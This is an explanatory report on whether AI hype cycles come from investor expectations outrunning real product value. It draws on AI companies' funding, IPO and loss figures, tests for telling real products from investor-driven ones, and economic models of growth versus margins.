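# Are AI hype cycles driven by investor expectations that outrun real product value?

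## What is the claim, and how are AI companies paid for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies get money from customers, who pay for what the product does now, and from investors, who pay for a share of what the company may earn later. Critics of the industry argue that investors' money has come to matter more than customers'. They say that some AI products exist mainly to attract investment or raise a share price, and that enthusiasm for AI rises and falls with investors' hopes. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, puts AI's share of US venture capital (money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares) at 82.7% in 2026, up from 35.3% in 2021.

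Elizabeth Lopatto's *Silicon Valley has forgotten what normal people want*, published in The Verge in April 2026, is a much-quoted statement of the argument. Lopatto writes that software and hardware makers used to find a need and fill it. Some time after the financial crisis, entrepreneurs came to believe that they should invent the future and consumers should go along with it. Companies then jumped from NFTs (tradable certificates of ownership for digital items) to the metaverse (virtual worlds that people enter through headsets) to large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Lopatto says all three "are built to make VCs [venture capitalists] and companies rich." NFTs let venture funds sell their holdings early, and Facebook stood to gain data on people's social lives and repeat sales of headsets from the metaverse.

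Lopatto judges AI less harshly, calling it "admittedly, more useful". She grants that consumers have taken up AI tools, "at least as long as they remain free", and sees some business use in sorting data and writing code. But she thinks only the US government could pay enough to justify what the models cost to build. In *Who Asked For This?*, Newport endorses her essay and likewise thinks language models have the most potential of the three.

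Much of the essay's evidence comes from Lopatto's own life, such as her enjoyment of planning holidays and the labour her dishwasher already saves her. That doesn't show what other people would pay for. A lack of demand before a product exists is also weak evidence that people won't want it. One of Newport's readers objected that nobody was asking for a thousand songs in a pocket before the iPod, which Lopatto herself cites as a product that met a need. The iPod also made Apple's investors rich, so a product that enriches investors may also serve its buyers. The important distinction is whether investors gain from customers' payments or from the next investor's willingness to pay more.

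The argument contains three claims, in rising order of strength:

1. *The labelling claim*: some firms gain from an AI label with little behind it.
2. *The steering claim*: investors' wishes steer what even capable firms build.
3. *The cycle claim*: investor expectations cause the rise and fall of AI enthusiasm as a whole.

Each claim needs its own evidence. One firm caught faking its AI is enough to establish the labelling claim, but a hundred such cases would not show why Google puts a chatbot in its office software. The steering claim needs evidence that a capable company built something different from what it would have built if customers' money had been its only incentive. The cycle claim needs evidence about timing and cause, because investors and the public may both be reacting to the same impressive new model. Even if investors did set off a boom, the products made during it could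 still be good.

Lopatto's essay is mostly about steering. In *The Hype is the Product*, rysiek (2025) makes a stronger claim, that the real clients of large listed technology companies are their shareholders. In this account, moving an organisation from one office suite to another is so much trouble that customers will put up with a product that is barely good enough, but shareholders still want growth. So the company switches on AI features for everyone, raises the price, and reports that AI use and revenue have both gone up. That would explain a rise in both figures even if no customer chose the feature. The argument fits established companies with captive users much better than young companies that charge by use, whose customers can cut their spending whenever they like.

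### Who pays, and who gets paid when

Customers' payments are the only money a company receives without giving someone a claim on its future. A start-up gets most of its other money by selling new shares to venture funds in a series of rounds. Its valuation is the price per share in the latest purchase multiplied by the total number of shares, so the sale of a few shares can set the valuation of the whole company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The first trades took place at $111.50 a share, which *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) translates into a valuation of more than $2 trillion, though nobody had paid that amount. By the close of the next day the price had fallen to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which reduced the valuation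 by about a fifth.

Venture funds and founders usually turn their shares into money when another company buys the start-up or when the start-up first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic (2026) reported that its offering covered 1,127,000,000 shares at $83, which comes to about $93.5 billion. Buyers paid that sum, which can be more than the company received. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before such a sale, provides for existing shareholders to sell alongside the company and states that the company gets nothing from their sales.

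Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth a reported $232 billion on the first day of trading, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. They could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. They must wait to sell the rest, and what they receive for those shares depends on what investors expect of Anthropic by then.

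Unlike all of these, lenders are owed interest on fixed dates whether or not the company prospers, and if it fails they rank ahead of shareholders for repayment. They gain nothing from growth beyond what repays the loan, so they care more about cash than about the distant future. Their priorities matter more now because AI funding is shifting from venture capital to debt and the largest technology companies' own funds. Huxiu reports an estimate of more than $680 billion for AI-related bond issues.

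The order in which people are paid is clearest when a company fails. Symbolics, which made specialised computers for the AI programs of the 1980s, sought bankruptcy protection in 1993. Its assets later sold for about $535,000, and its shareholders got nothing. Investors in a more recent type of deal have done better. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.ai, a chatbot start-up, and hired its founder Noam Shazeer. Such fees usually go first to repay investors, according to Huxiu, while the staff who stay and the investors who arrive later carry more of the risk. Character.ai sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Early investors can therefore profit from a company that never supports itself. Ordinary finance supports this part of Lopatto's complaint. It can happen without deception if a buyer expects the company to be worth more than it turns out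 to be.

The same arrangements explain how a company can operate for years without a profit. A company closes when it runs out of cash, and a loss does not lead to that as long as investors keep replacing the money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar it took in, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors summarises in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has needed much less of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. How long a company can keep running at a loss depends on investor patience, meaning how long, and through how large a loss, investors will fund it before they demand cash returns.

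Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, the regular payments by which many companies pass profits on to shareholders. For now, shareholders can get money out only by selling their shares to someone else, who must also believe in future profits.

### Why a price rests on future profit

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. If investors can get 10% a year on investments of similar risk, they will pay $100 now for $110 in a year. Calculating what future money is worth today is called discounting.

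Suppose a firm will make a profit of $1 billion next year and the same every year after. Discounted at 10%, the whole endless stream is worth $10 billion. If the profit grows at a steady rate, the sum has a simple form:

value today = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If next year's profit is $1 billion, the firm is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20 billion, with growth of 5% a year, and $50 billion with growth of 8%. No firm grows at 8% forever, and analysts normally assume a fast stretch followed by a slow one, but the firm's value still depends heavily on expected growth. At 8% growth, the first five years of profit account for only about $4.4 billion of the $50 billion, so more than nine-tenths of the price comes from profits expected after that.

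The price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by a year's earnings per share, expresses the same thing. Based on next year's earnings, the ratio is 10 for the firm that does not grow and 50 for the firm growing at 8%. Investors call the second firm's share a growth stock, meaning its price is high relative to current earnings because they expect earnings to grow fast. If they lower their growth forecast from 8% to 5%, the firm loses 60% of its value, even if it has lost no customers. The writer Cory Doctorow bases an argument about managers' motives on that danger.

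Anthropic's short record is compatible with revenue next year of either about $82 billion or $193 billion, and an investor's return depends heavily on which it is. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the ten-year return for a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that revenue eventually grows as fast as that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, did in its best decade. The buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year with the lower revenue, which is less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond, and 11.4% to 13.9% with the higher.

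News about one company can move the price of another for the same reason. On 4 December 2026, shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, fell by nearly 8%. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) links the fall to a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets and to another that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late. Both reports came out on the same day, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall.

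### Revenue, losses and cash

Because so much depends on growth, it matters which revenue figure a company publishes. Revenue is what the company earned from customers over a stated period. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives Anthropic's formula as usage fees from the last 28 days times 13, plus monthly subscription fees times 12. At the end of October 2026, this came to about $81 billion. Revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, and revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. None of these figures is false, but they differ because the company was growing fast. The run rate will match a full year's revenue only if customers keep spending as they did in October.

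One customer's mistake can inflate an AI company's run rate, which is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relayed an anonymous consultant's story of a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set usage limits. That spending would add $6 billion to the run rate.

Losses need the same care. An operating loss is the loss from running the business, before financing items and changes in the value of securities. A net loss includes those items. The gap between them can be enormous, as Anthropic's results for January to June 2026 show:

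| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $1.6 billion profit |
| Operating result | $693 million loss |
| Net result | $80.7 billion loss |
| Free cash flow | about $3.45 billion positive |

Convertible notes accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion on terms that allow an exchange for shares worth $1 billion at the time, and the shares then triple in value, the company owes something worth $3 billion. It records a $2 billion loss without paying any cash. Anthropic's net loss was so large because investors had come to value the company much more highly, so the figure does not prove that its products are unprofitable.

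The adjusted figure misleads in the other direction. It leaves out the shares Anthropic gives to staff as pay and some charitable gifts. Pay in shares uses no cash, but it is a cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show a similar gap, between a net loss of $60.4 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Even the operating loss was larger than the year's revenue.

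Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, the money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, subtracts $482 million of capital spending from $3.93 billion of operating cash for the same half-year, leaving about $3.45 billion. Capital spending is so small because Anthropic has mostly rented its computers, so suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft pay to buy them. Free cash flow therefore looks better at a company that rents than at one that builds, even where both depend on the same machines. It also leaves out rent that a company has promised to pay in later years.

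### Hype cycles and bubbles

In a hype cycle, expectations of a technology rise beyond what it yet delivers, then disappointment follows, and sometimes recovery. The best-known diagram of one, by the research firm Gartner, shows a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment and then a climb towards real productivity. Stringham (2026), who helps mid-sized companies put AI to use, argues in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that different AI tools are at different points on that curve. Self-driving cars have been through roughly the whole cycle. According to Huxiu, their funding fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. These figures cover only investment, and whether investors lead such cycles or follow them still has to be tested.

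In a bubble, investors pay far more for an asset than a sober estimate of its future profits justifies, often because they expect to resell it for even more.

Overconfident forecasts about AI and overpriced shares can each occur without the other. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine years, but no share price depended on the forecast. Conversely, the firm that investors valued at $50 billion because they expected 8% growth may have a product that does everything its makers promised, yet anyone who buys at that price will lose heavily if growth turns out to be 5%. Pinheiro (2026) argues in *AI Financial Bubble* that AI may transform the economy and still lose investors money. This can happen when competing companies cut their prices, because the gains then go to customers.

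A product with little use left can be cheap enough that nobody overpays for it. Symbolics' assets, for example, sold for $535,000 after ordinary workstations had replaced its machines.

Therefore, knowing that a product is useful is not enough to tell whether its maker's shares are overpriced. A crash in the shares does not prove that the product was useless, or even that there was a bubble. The investors who paid $50 billion may have made a forecast that was reasonable given what was known at the time but turned out to be wrong.

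## How can a real product be told from one made for investors?

A company's shares can crash while its product stays useful, so judging the product takes a separate test. One such test is to ask whether the company would make the product in this form if only customers could pay for it. Customers here include advertisers, who pay for many services that users get free.

Taken literally, that question would rule out every new factory and every new drug, because somebody has to pay for the work before there is anything to sell. A fairer test is whether anyone would fund the product in advance if they could never resell their shares and could receive only a portion of what customers eventually pay above the product's costs. A product fails this test if funding it makes sense only because another investor will later pay more for the shares.

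The words "in this form" matter because investors can change a product without being the only reason it exists. A company might release a translation tool a year early or give it away because investors want to see fast growth, even if it would have built the tool anyway.

In this report, a product counts as real if enough customers would buy it at a price that covers its costs, either now or on a stated and testable path. It counts as a hype product if its main return to its maker is investment or a higher share price. A product can meet both definitions, because it can cover its costs and still earn its maker far more through the share price. It can also meet neither, if a company builds it in good faith for customers who turn out not to want it and it fails.

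### An invented subscription service

Nobody can directly observe how a product would do without investors' money, but raising its price comes close to testing this. Suppose a service has 1 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Each subscriber costs $30 a month to serve, and the company also has fixed costs of $20 million a year, regardless of the number of subscribers. Investors cover the loss. The company then raises the price to $35. The table shows yearly figures for two possible outcomes.

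| | $20 a month, 1 million subscribers | $35 a month, 700,000 stay | $35 a month, 50,000 stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $240 million | $294 million | $21 million |
| Cost of serving | $360 million | $252 million | $18 million |
| Fixed costs | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result | $140 million loss | $22 million profit | $17 million loss |

Before the price rise, the accounts look the same in both cases. They show that a million people will pay $20 a month, but not how many would pay more. At $35, each subscriber contributes $60 a year towards the fixed costs, so the company needs about 333,000 subscribers to break even. It could test this cheaply by charging $35 to 10,000 randomly chosen subscribers and seeing whether more than a third stay.

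The company may not want to find out how many subscribers would stay at a higher price. In the bad case, the price rise cuts the yearly loss from $140 million to $17 million but drives away 95% of the subscribers, which would be a disaster for a company whose valuation depends on subscriber growth.

Even a careful experiment can mislead, because some people take months to cancel. Others may leave because a rival uses investors' money to keep selling a similar service for $20, though they would have paid $35 if every company had to cover its costs. The cost of serving each subscriber can also fall. With a million subscribers at $20, the company would break even if that cost dropped from $30 to about $18.33 a month. Selling below cost is reasonable if the company has good grounds to expect such a drop, and it can state in advance how far the cost must fall and by when.

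A real product differs from one made for investors by degree. Even in the good case, 300,000 of the original million subscribers would not pay $35. The product is real, but its market at that price is smaller than the original subscriber count.

### Signs that outsiders can look for

Outsiders rarely get to see an experiment like this. The closest substitute is to compare the price with the cost of serving a customer, excluding research on future products. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it took in during 2025, but that total includes research, so it does not show whether the price covers the cost of serving customers. A company can cut research to stop losing money on it, but if it loses money serving each customer, its losses grow as more customers join.

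Retention after a discount or free trial ends also helps show whether customers value a product, if the figures cover the same customers over time. If 100,000 people leave when their discount ends and 120,000 new ones join on the same offer, the total number of customers rises even though hardly anyone wants to pay full price.

Revenue from an unconnected buyer is better evidence of demand than revenue from a firm that owns shares in the seller, because the shareholder gains if its own purchases raise the seller's valuation. The tie is closer in circular financing, where a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's goods. But a firm may also buy shares in a supplier because it likes the product, so a financial tie justifies closer scrutiny but doesn't prove that the demand is fake.

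Some companies present work done by people as the work of AI. For example, a firm might charge $10 to process an invoice and tell investors that the computing costs $1, when a clerk actually does the job for $9. The customer gets a correct invoice at a fair price, but investors think the firm makes $9 on each invoice when it makes $1, and they expect it to grow without hiring. Openly paying people to check an AI's output, by contrast, is ordinary business.

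Announcements are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest, since any company that raises money has to talk to investors. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, has made announcements for both developers and investors. Its *Inkling* (2026) introduces a model to developers, with test results and a link to try it. Four months earlier, the company had announced a partnership with Nvidia, which it described in terms of gigawatts of computing and "a significant investment" (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026).

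Readers of a funding announcement can check whether it names a customer and whether any revenue figure comes from one good month. State of AI's *The Funding Round Is No Longer a Signal* (2026), a commentary on a marketing firm's site, recommends both checks. It argues that a funding round no longer shows that a product works, and that the event worth waiting for is "someone shipping something that a stranger pays for twice". The second payment matters because a customer may make the first out of curiosity.

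### Cheap services, unwanted features and fakes

Uber initially sold a useful service below cost. In *Blinded by the Hype*, a June 2022 essay, technology scholar Lee Vinsel and technology consultant Jeffrey Funk put the company's losses at $29.5 billion and blamed them largely on artificially low fares. They expected Uber to keep raising fares until only well-off people used it often. But enough riders paid the higher fares for Uber to make its first annual operating profit in 2023, so the low fares had exaggerated demand without creating all of it.

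An AI feature added to mature software is harder to judge, because customers pay for the whole package. As rysiek's argument about office suites implies, revenue and usage figures can't show whether customers want the feature when the maker switches it on for everyone. A better test is to keep selling the old version, say at $10 a month, and see how many customers pay $2 more for the version with AI.

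A feature that few customers requested was not necessarily built for investors. Managers may fear losing paying customers to a rival that has it. The answer can also differ between features of the same program. People might gladly pay for automatic meeting summaries but not want an assistant that offers to write their emails.

Outright fakery is the simplest case for investors, because the maker has lied to them about what they are buying, but the fake may still be useful to customers. If the invoice firm's customers are happy with the work its hidden staff do, the firm has a real clerical service even though its AI product is fictitious. Prosecutors have brought fraud cases over this kind of hidden staffing.

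### Laboratories funded before they have a product

Most of these signs are missing at Safe Superintelligence because it has never sold anything. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They said this was the company's entire product plan (Hetzner, 2024). By late 2026 the company had released no model, product or research paper, according to FutureSearch's set of forecasts, *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*

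FutureSearch counts about $8 billion of investment in SSI over three rounds. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion the following April at $32 billion. Nvidia reportedly invested the remaining $5 billion in July 2026, though neither company disclosed the figure (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in the seven months between the first two rounds, while the company showed the public nothing. Investors may have seen promising results in private, but outsiders cannot check this.

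The company may still pass the counterfactual test, because someone who expects customers to pay enormous sums for superintelligence could sensibly fund it without planning to resell the shares. It also behaves oddly for a company that mainly wants a higher valuation. It has staged no demonstrations, and in 2025 it reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy it. However, publishing nothing could also protect its valuation, because it avoids publishing disappointing results.

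Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence is weaker evidence of the laboratory's promise than the same sum from an ordinary fund would be, because Nvidia can expect to get some of its money back as sales even if the research fails. The laboratory said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and the deal gives it access to Nvidia's newest chips. The claim that its research is now "worth scaling" is the laboratory's own judgement.

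The larger difficulty is that nobody can say when Safe Superintelligence's plan will have failed. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) cites Sutskever's estimate that systems which learn as people do will become superhuman in 5 to 20 years. With a range that wide, investors could wait until the 2040s without learning that they were wrong. The company has stated a path to a product, but outsiders cannot yet test that path.

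Thinking Machines Lab started from the same position. It had no revenue or products when it sought its first funding round, according to Reuters' *A16z eyes leading mega round in former OpenAI CTO’s startup Thinking Machines* (2025), and it raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Since then it has given outsiders much more to examine. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning AI models, or training existing models further for particular jobs. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model that anyone can download and adapt. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that the company does not aim to make money from Inkling. Its revenue comes from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates.

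Bridgewater had a reason to pay for Tinker that was unrelated to the valuation of its maker, Thinking Machines. Researchers used Tinker to fine-tune an open model on financial data, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the result beat the best proprietary models on tests of financial reasoning at less than a tenth of the cost. This is one favourable case from a collaboration with the customer, so it is weak evidence of how many other firms would benefit. But Bridgewater is not among the investors named in FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round*, which include Nvidia, the chipmaker AMD and the trading firm Jane Street. The same forecast cites a report that Thinking Machines had passed a run rate of $100 million by September 2026.

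It is unknown whether that revenue covers the cost of earning it. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that Tinker charges by use and that Thinking Machines must pay for the chips and technical staff behind it. Giving Inkling away can make sense if it brings developers to Tinker. But people can also download the model and run it with another provider, so Inkling's popularity alone would not show that the plan is working. A fair test would compare Inkling's cost with the extra Tinker revenue it brings in.

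Thinking Machines plans to deploy far more computing power than demand from Tinker's current customers would justify. It has agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, which FutureSearch estimates will cost something like $50 billion, or about 500 times the reported run rate. Tinker may well be a real product, but the order for chips is a bet on models that do not exist yet.

The company's valuation has changed far more than its business. In November 2025 the company was in talks at a valuation of $50 billion. Those talks collapsed in January, and in August 2026 existing shareholders were selling at prices that implied about $13.5 billion. By September the company was in talks again, at $40 billion or more. Three co-founders had left for OpenAI in January, and in a young laboratory the researchers are much of what investors are paying for. State of AI therefore goes too far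 when it says of the first reversal that nothing about the business had changed in either direction.

The $40 billion figure also needs caution because it comes from negotiations, not a sale. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put the amount sought at $1 billion or more, then revised it to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) attributes the details to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. A fund that already owns shares has an interest in a high price. Two months later, Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the round was still in preparation and a third of the team had left.

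### Customers' spending as the judge

Vinsel and Funk propose a simpler test for a technology as a whole, which is to look at how much customers spend on it and whether the companies selling it make a profit, and to ignore the news and share prices. They argue that people adopt a technology when it seems easy enough to use and helps them do something worthwhile. A technology's usefulness should therefore show up in its sales, even where official productivity statistics miss the benefit. Investors also respond to exciting stories, so their purchases are a less reliable guide.

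The dot-com boom supports this view. By 2000, according to Vinsel and Funk, online shopping brought in $446 billion a year and internet software $282 billion, both in 2020 dollars. Internet shares then crashed, but people went on shopping online. Share prices were therefore a poor guide to the internet's value, which they overstated in 1999 and understated in 2002.

The same test had a mixed record when applied to AI. In 2022 Vinsel and Funk put the AI market at $17 billion and concluded that people were not buying the much-promoted new technologies in large numbers. They expected the bubble to leave less behind than the dot-com boom had. But Anthropic alone earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The $17 billion figure may have measured demand in 2022 accurately, but it could not measure what customers would spend on products that did not yet exist.

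Parts of the industry still lose money. OpenAI, for example, had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. Readers need to consider customer spending and profit together, because a company can increase sales by charging less than its costs. The invented subscription service took in $240 million a year while losing $140 million. Some of the spending on AI also comes from start-ups that depend on venture capital, and it will last only as long as their funding does.

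### Telling patience from hype

Many successful companies would have failed a test of current profits for years. Amazon opened its online shop in 1995 and did not report a full year's profit until 2003. Vinsel and Funk themselves name it among the important companies that came out of the dot-com bust. A marketplace is of little use to buyers until sellers join, so its owner may have to subsidise one side or both at the start. Research can take even longer to become profitable.

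This reply is correct, but the maker of a hopeless product can also ask for more time and mention Amazon. People seldom mention the companies that asked for time and then closed. A useful test has to distinguish a real product from a hopeless one before the profits arrive or the money runs out.

A drug company may spend ten years without a product, but it tests its drug in a series of trials with goals set in advance, and a regulator examines the results. Investors can stop paying after a failed trial. An AI laboratory could do something similar by stating what its system should be able to do by a certain date and at what cost, then letting an outside organisation measure it. Research often runs late, so a missed target would not prove that the work was hype, but it would be a bad sign if the company quietly replaced the target and raised more money at a higher valuation.

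For a company that already has customers, the most useful evidence is what happens as it grows. Its losses are plausibly a patient investment if each new customer pays more than they cost to serve, even though research keeps the company unprofitable overall, or if the cost of doing the same task keeps falling on a schedule the company announced. Customers who joined two years ago should still be paying full price. Another sign is whether the founders and early investors are keeping their shares or have already sold most of them to later investors.

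Thinking Machines could supply much of this evidence by publishing Tinker's margins and retention figures. Safe Superintelligence has no customers to report on, but it could publish a result for other laboratories to check. FutureSearch gives a 30% chance that Safe Superintelligence will make its first public release by the end of 2028 and that it will be a research publication or demonstration. It gives a 42% chance that the company will have released nothing by then.

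## Why would a company build for investors rather than customers?

Safe Superintelligence has no customers, but most companies that sell AI do, and neglecting them costs money. Managers will accept that cost only if a higher share price is worth more to them and something other than serving customers will raise it. Critics and economists have proposed several ways this could happen, and they disagree most about whether it requires investors to be mistaken.

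### When a company runs out of new customers

A company that dominates its market has little room left to grow there. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, gives the example of Google in *How much (little) are the AI companies making?*, a 2025 post on his site Pluralistic. Once Google handled 90% of web searches, it had few searchers left to win. Investors mark shares down when growth ends. Doctorow thinks the largest technology companies have delayed that drop with a series of growth stories, including the metaverse, cryptocurrency and now AI, each of which only has to look plausible until the next one is ready.

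In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, an interview about his 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Doctorow argues that managers chase growth for two practical reasons rather than out of ideology. Much of their wealth is in shares, and a company with expensive shares can use them instead of cash to hire engineers and buy other firms. By his figures, investors pay $118 for each dollar of Tesla's profit and $8.60 for each dollar of Ford's, so Tesla can easily outbid Ford. Like rysiek, he thinks companies push AI features on users so that managers can tell investors people are "using AI".

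The growth formula partly supports this fear of a markdown. If investors want a return of 9% a year and a company pays out all its earnings, expected growth of 5% gives a price-earnings ratio of 25. Cutting the forecast to 2% lowers the ratio to about 14 and reduces the share price by 43%.

That is a heavy loss, but smaller than the one Doctorow describes, in which shares fall to "a tenth or less" of their old price. Investors would have to expect earnings to shrink by 31% a year for a share with a ratio of 25 to fall that far. Only a share as expensive as Tesla's is in danger of such a fall. At the same 9%, its ratio of 118 implies growth of about 8.2% a year forever. If investors came to expect no growth, the ratio would fall to 11, a loss of 91%.

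The formula also overstates the value of growth, because it assumes that growth costs nothing. Suppose instead that each dollar the company reinvests adds 10 cents a year to its profits. Growth of 5% then uses up half the earnings, which leaves half for shareholders and gives a ratio of 12.5. Growth of 2% uses up a fifth, and the ratio is 11.4. Cutting the growth forecast from 5% to 2% now costs shareholders 9% instead of 43%. Growth adds much to a share price only if new investment earns well above what investors could get elsewhere. A company whose growth depends on expensive data centres therefore has to persuade investors that AI will be very profitable, not just that sales will rise.

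Doctorow also makes paying with shares sound easier than it is. He says a growth company creates them by typing numbers into a spreadsheet, but issuing new shares leaves the existing owners with a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares at $100 and issues 100 million more to buy a start-up worth $10 billion. If $100 is a fair price, the old shareholders end up with 91% of a $110 billion company, which is the $100 billion they had before. If the company was really worth only $50 billion before the purchase, they end up with 91% of $60 billion, or about $54.5 billion. They gain about $4.5 billion, and the start-up's owners lose the same amount.

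The advantage comes mostly from overpriced shares. Baker and Wurgler (2011) report evidence that some buyers exploit this overpricing in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a survey of research on mispriced shares and company decisions. Companies that bought others with their own shares went on to earn poor returns. Companies whose purchases fell through for outside reasons did even worse, as one would expect if completing a purchase limited the losses from an overpriced share.

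Large companies have another reason to put AI everywhere, since it might replace what they sell. If a search company earns $100 billion a year and sees a one-in-five chance that chatbots will take half of it, spending up to $10 billion a year to remove that risk is sensible, even if the company has no outside shareholders. An outsider looking at the product could not tell this motive from the one Doctorow describes.

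The metaverse fits Doctorow's account badly. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost $13.7 billion on its headsets and virtual worlds in 2022, and its shares fell by almost two-thirds that year, partly because investors disliked the spending. A company that wanted only a growth story for investors would have dropped the project, but Meta continued and lost another $16.1 billion on it in 2023. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could ignore the share price, and he seems to have believed in the project.

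The argument also explains little about OpenAI or Anthropic, which have not run out of new customers. Researchers could test it on older companies by comparing rivals with different types of owners. If Doctorow is right, listed companies whose main market has stopped growing and whose managers can sell their shares soon should be the first to add intrusive AI features. Privately owned software makers that face the same competition should be slower to add them. If companies add these features mainly because they fear being displaced, ownership should make little difference.

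### Growth or profit margins

Doctorow assumes that investors want growth. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, show how managers and investors can lock each other into pursuing it even when everyone is rational. They begin with Amazon. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders that the company had spent four years on growth and then almost two on cutting costs. Stock analysts changed their minds over the same period. In February 1999, an analyst at Bear Stearns wrote that gross margins mattered in ordinary shops but not online. By March 2001, an analyst at Lehman Brothers was insisting that Amazon raise them. Amazon might have been following the analysts, or the analysts might have been following Amazon. In Aghion and Stein's model, managers and investors each respond to the other.

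A manager in the model has a fixed amount of effort to divide between selling more and earning more on each sale. Four quantities matter:

- *e* is the share of effort that goes into growth, which leaves 1 − *e* for margins.
- *a* is the manager's ability, which nobody knows in advance, though everyone knows the average.
- *q* is the size of the untapped market.
- *α* is the weight the manager gives to the current share price. At *α* = 1 she cares about it as much as about this year's profit.

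This year's profit is the sum of a sales part and a margins part:

sales part = *a* × *e* × *q* + luck

margins part = *a* × (1 − *e*) + luck

A manager who ignores the share price puts all her effort into growth if *q* is above 1 and into margins if it is below 1.

Investors see both parts of the profit but not how the manager divided her effort. The share price is their forecast of next year's profit, which depends on her ability and a fraction *ρ* of this year's luck, so they want to know her ability. They can learn most about it from the part of the profit she was trying to increase. Aghion and Stein compare her to a pupil who speaks no French, which is evidence about the pupil's talent only if the pupil has been taking French classes.

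Investors who believe the manager is pursuing growth therefore give a sales surprise this weight:

(*q* × *v* + *ρ* × *u*) ÷ (*q*² × *v* + *u*)

Here *v* measures how uncertain investors are about ability, and *u* measures how much luck affects sales. They give a margins surprise only the weight *ρ* because they attribute it entirely to luck. If *v* and *u* are both 1, *ρ* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, an unexpected dollar of sales raises the price by about 55 cents, and an unexpected dollar from margins raises it by 10 cents. If investors believe the manager is working on margins, and luck affects margins as much as sales, the two weights swap.

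At *q* = 0.8 the manager should work on margins. Suppose average ability is worth $10 million, so margins would bring in $10 million and growth $8 million, and let *α* be 1. The table shows the profit plus share price the manager can expect, in millions of dollars.

| | Manager pursues growth | Manager pursues margins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors expect growth | 8 + 10 = 18 | 10 + 6.6 = 16.6 |
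| Investors expect margins | 8 + 5.3 = 13.3 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

In the top row, investors expect the manager to pursue growth. If she does, the price stays at their forecast of $10 million. If she switches to margins, she earns $2 million more, but sales come in $8 million short, which takes $4.4 million off the price, and the better margins add back only $1 million. She therefore does best to stay with growth. In the bottom row, the same reasoning keeps her working on margins. Investors are right in both rows and pay no premium for growth, yet the company gives up $2 million of profit in the top row.

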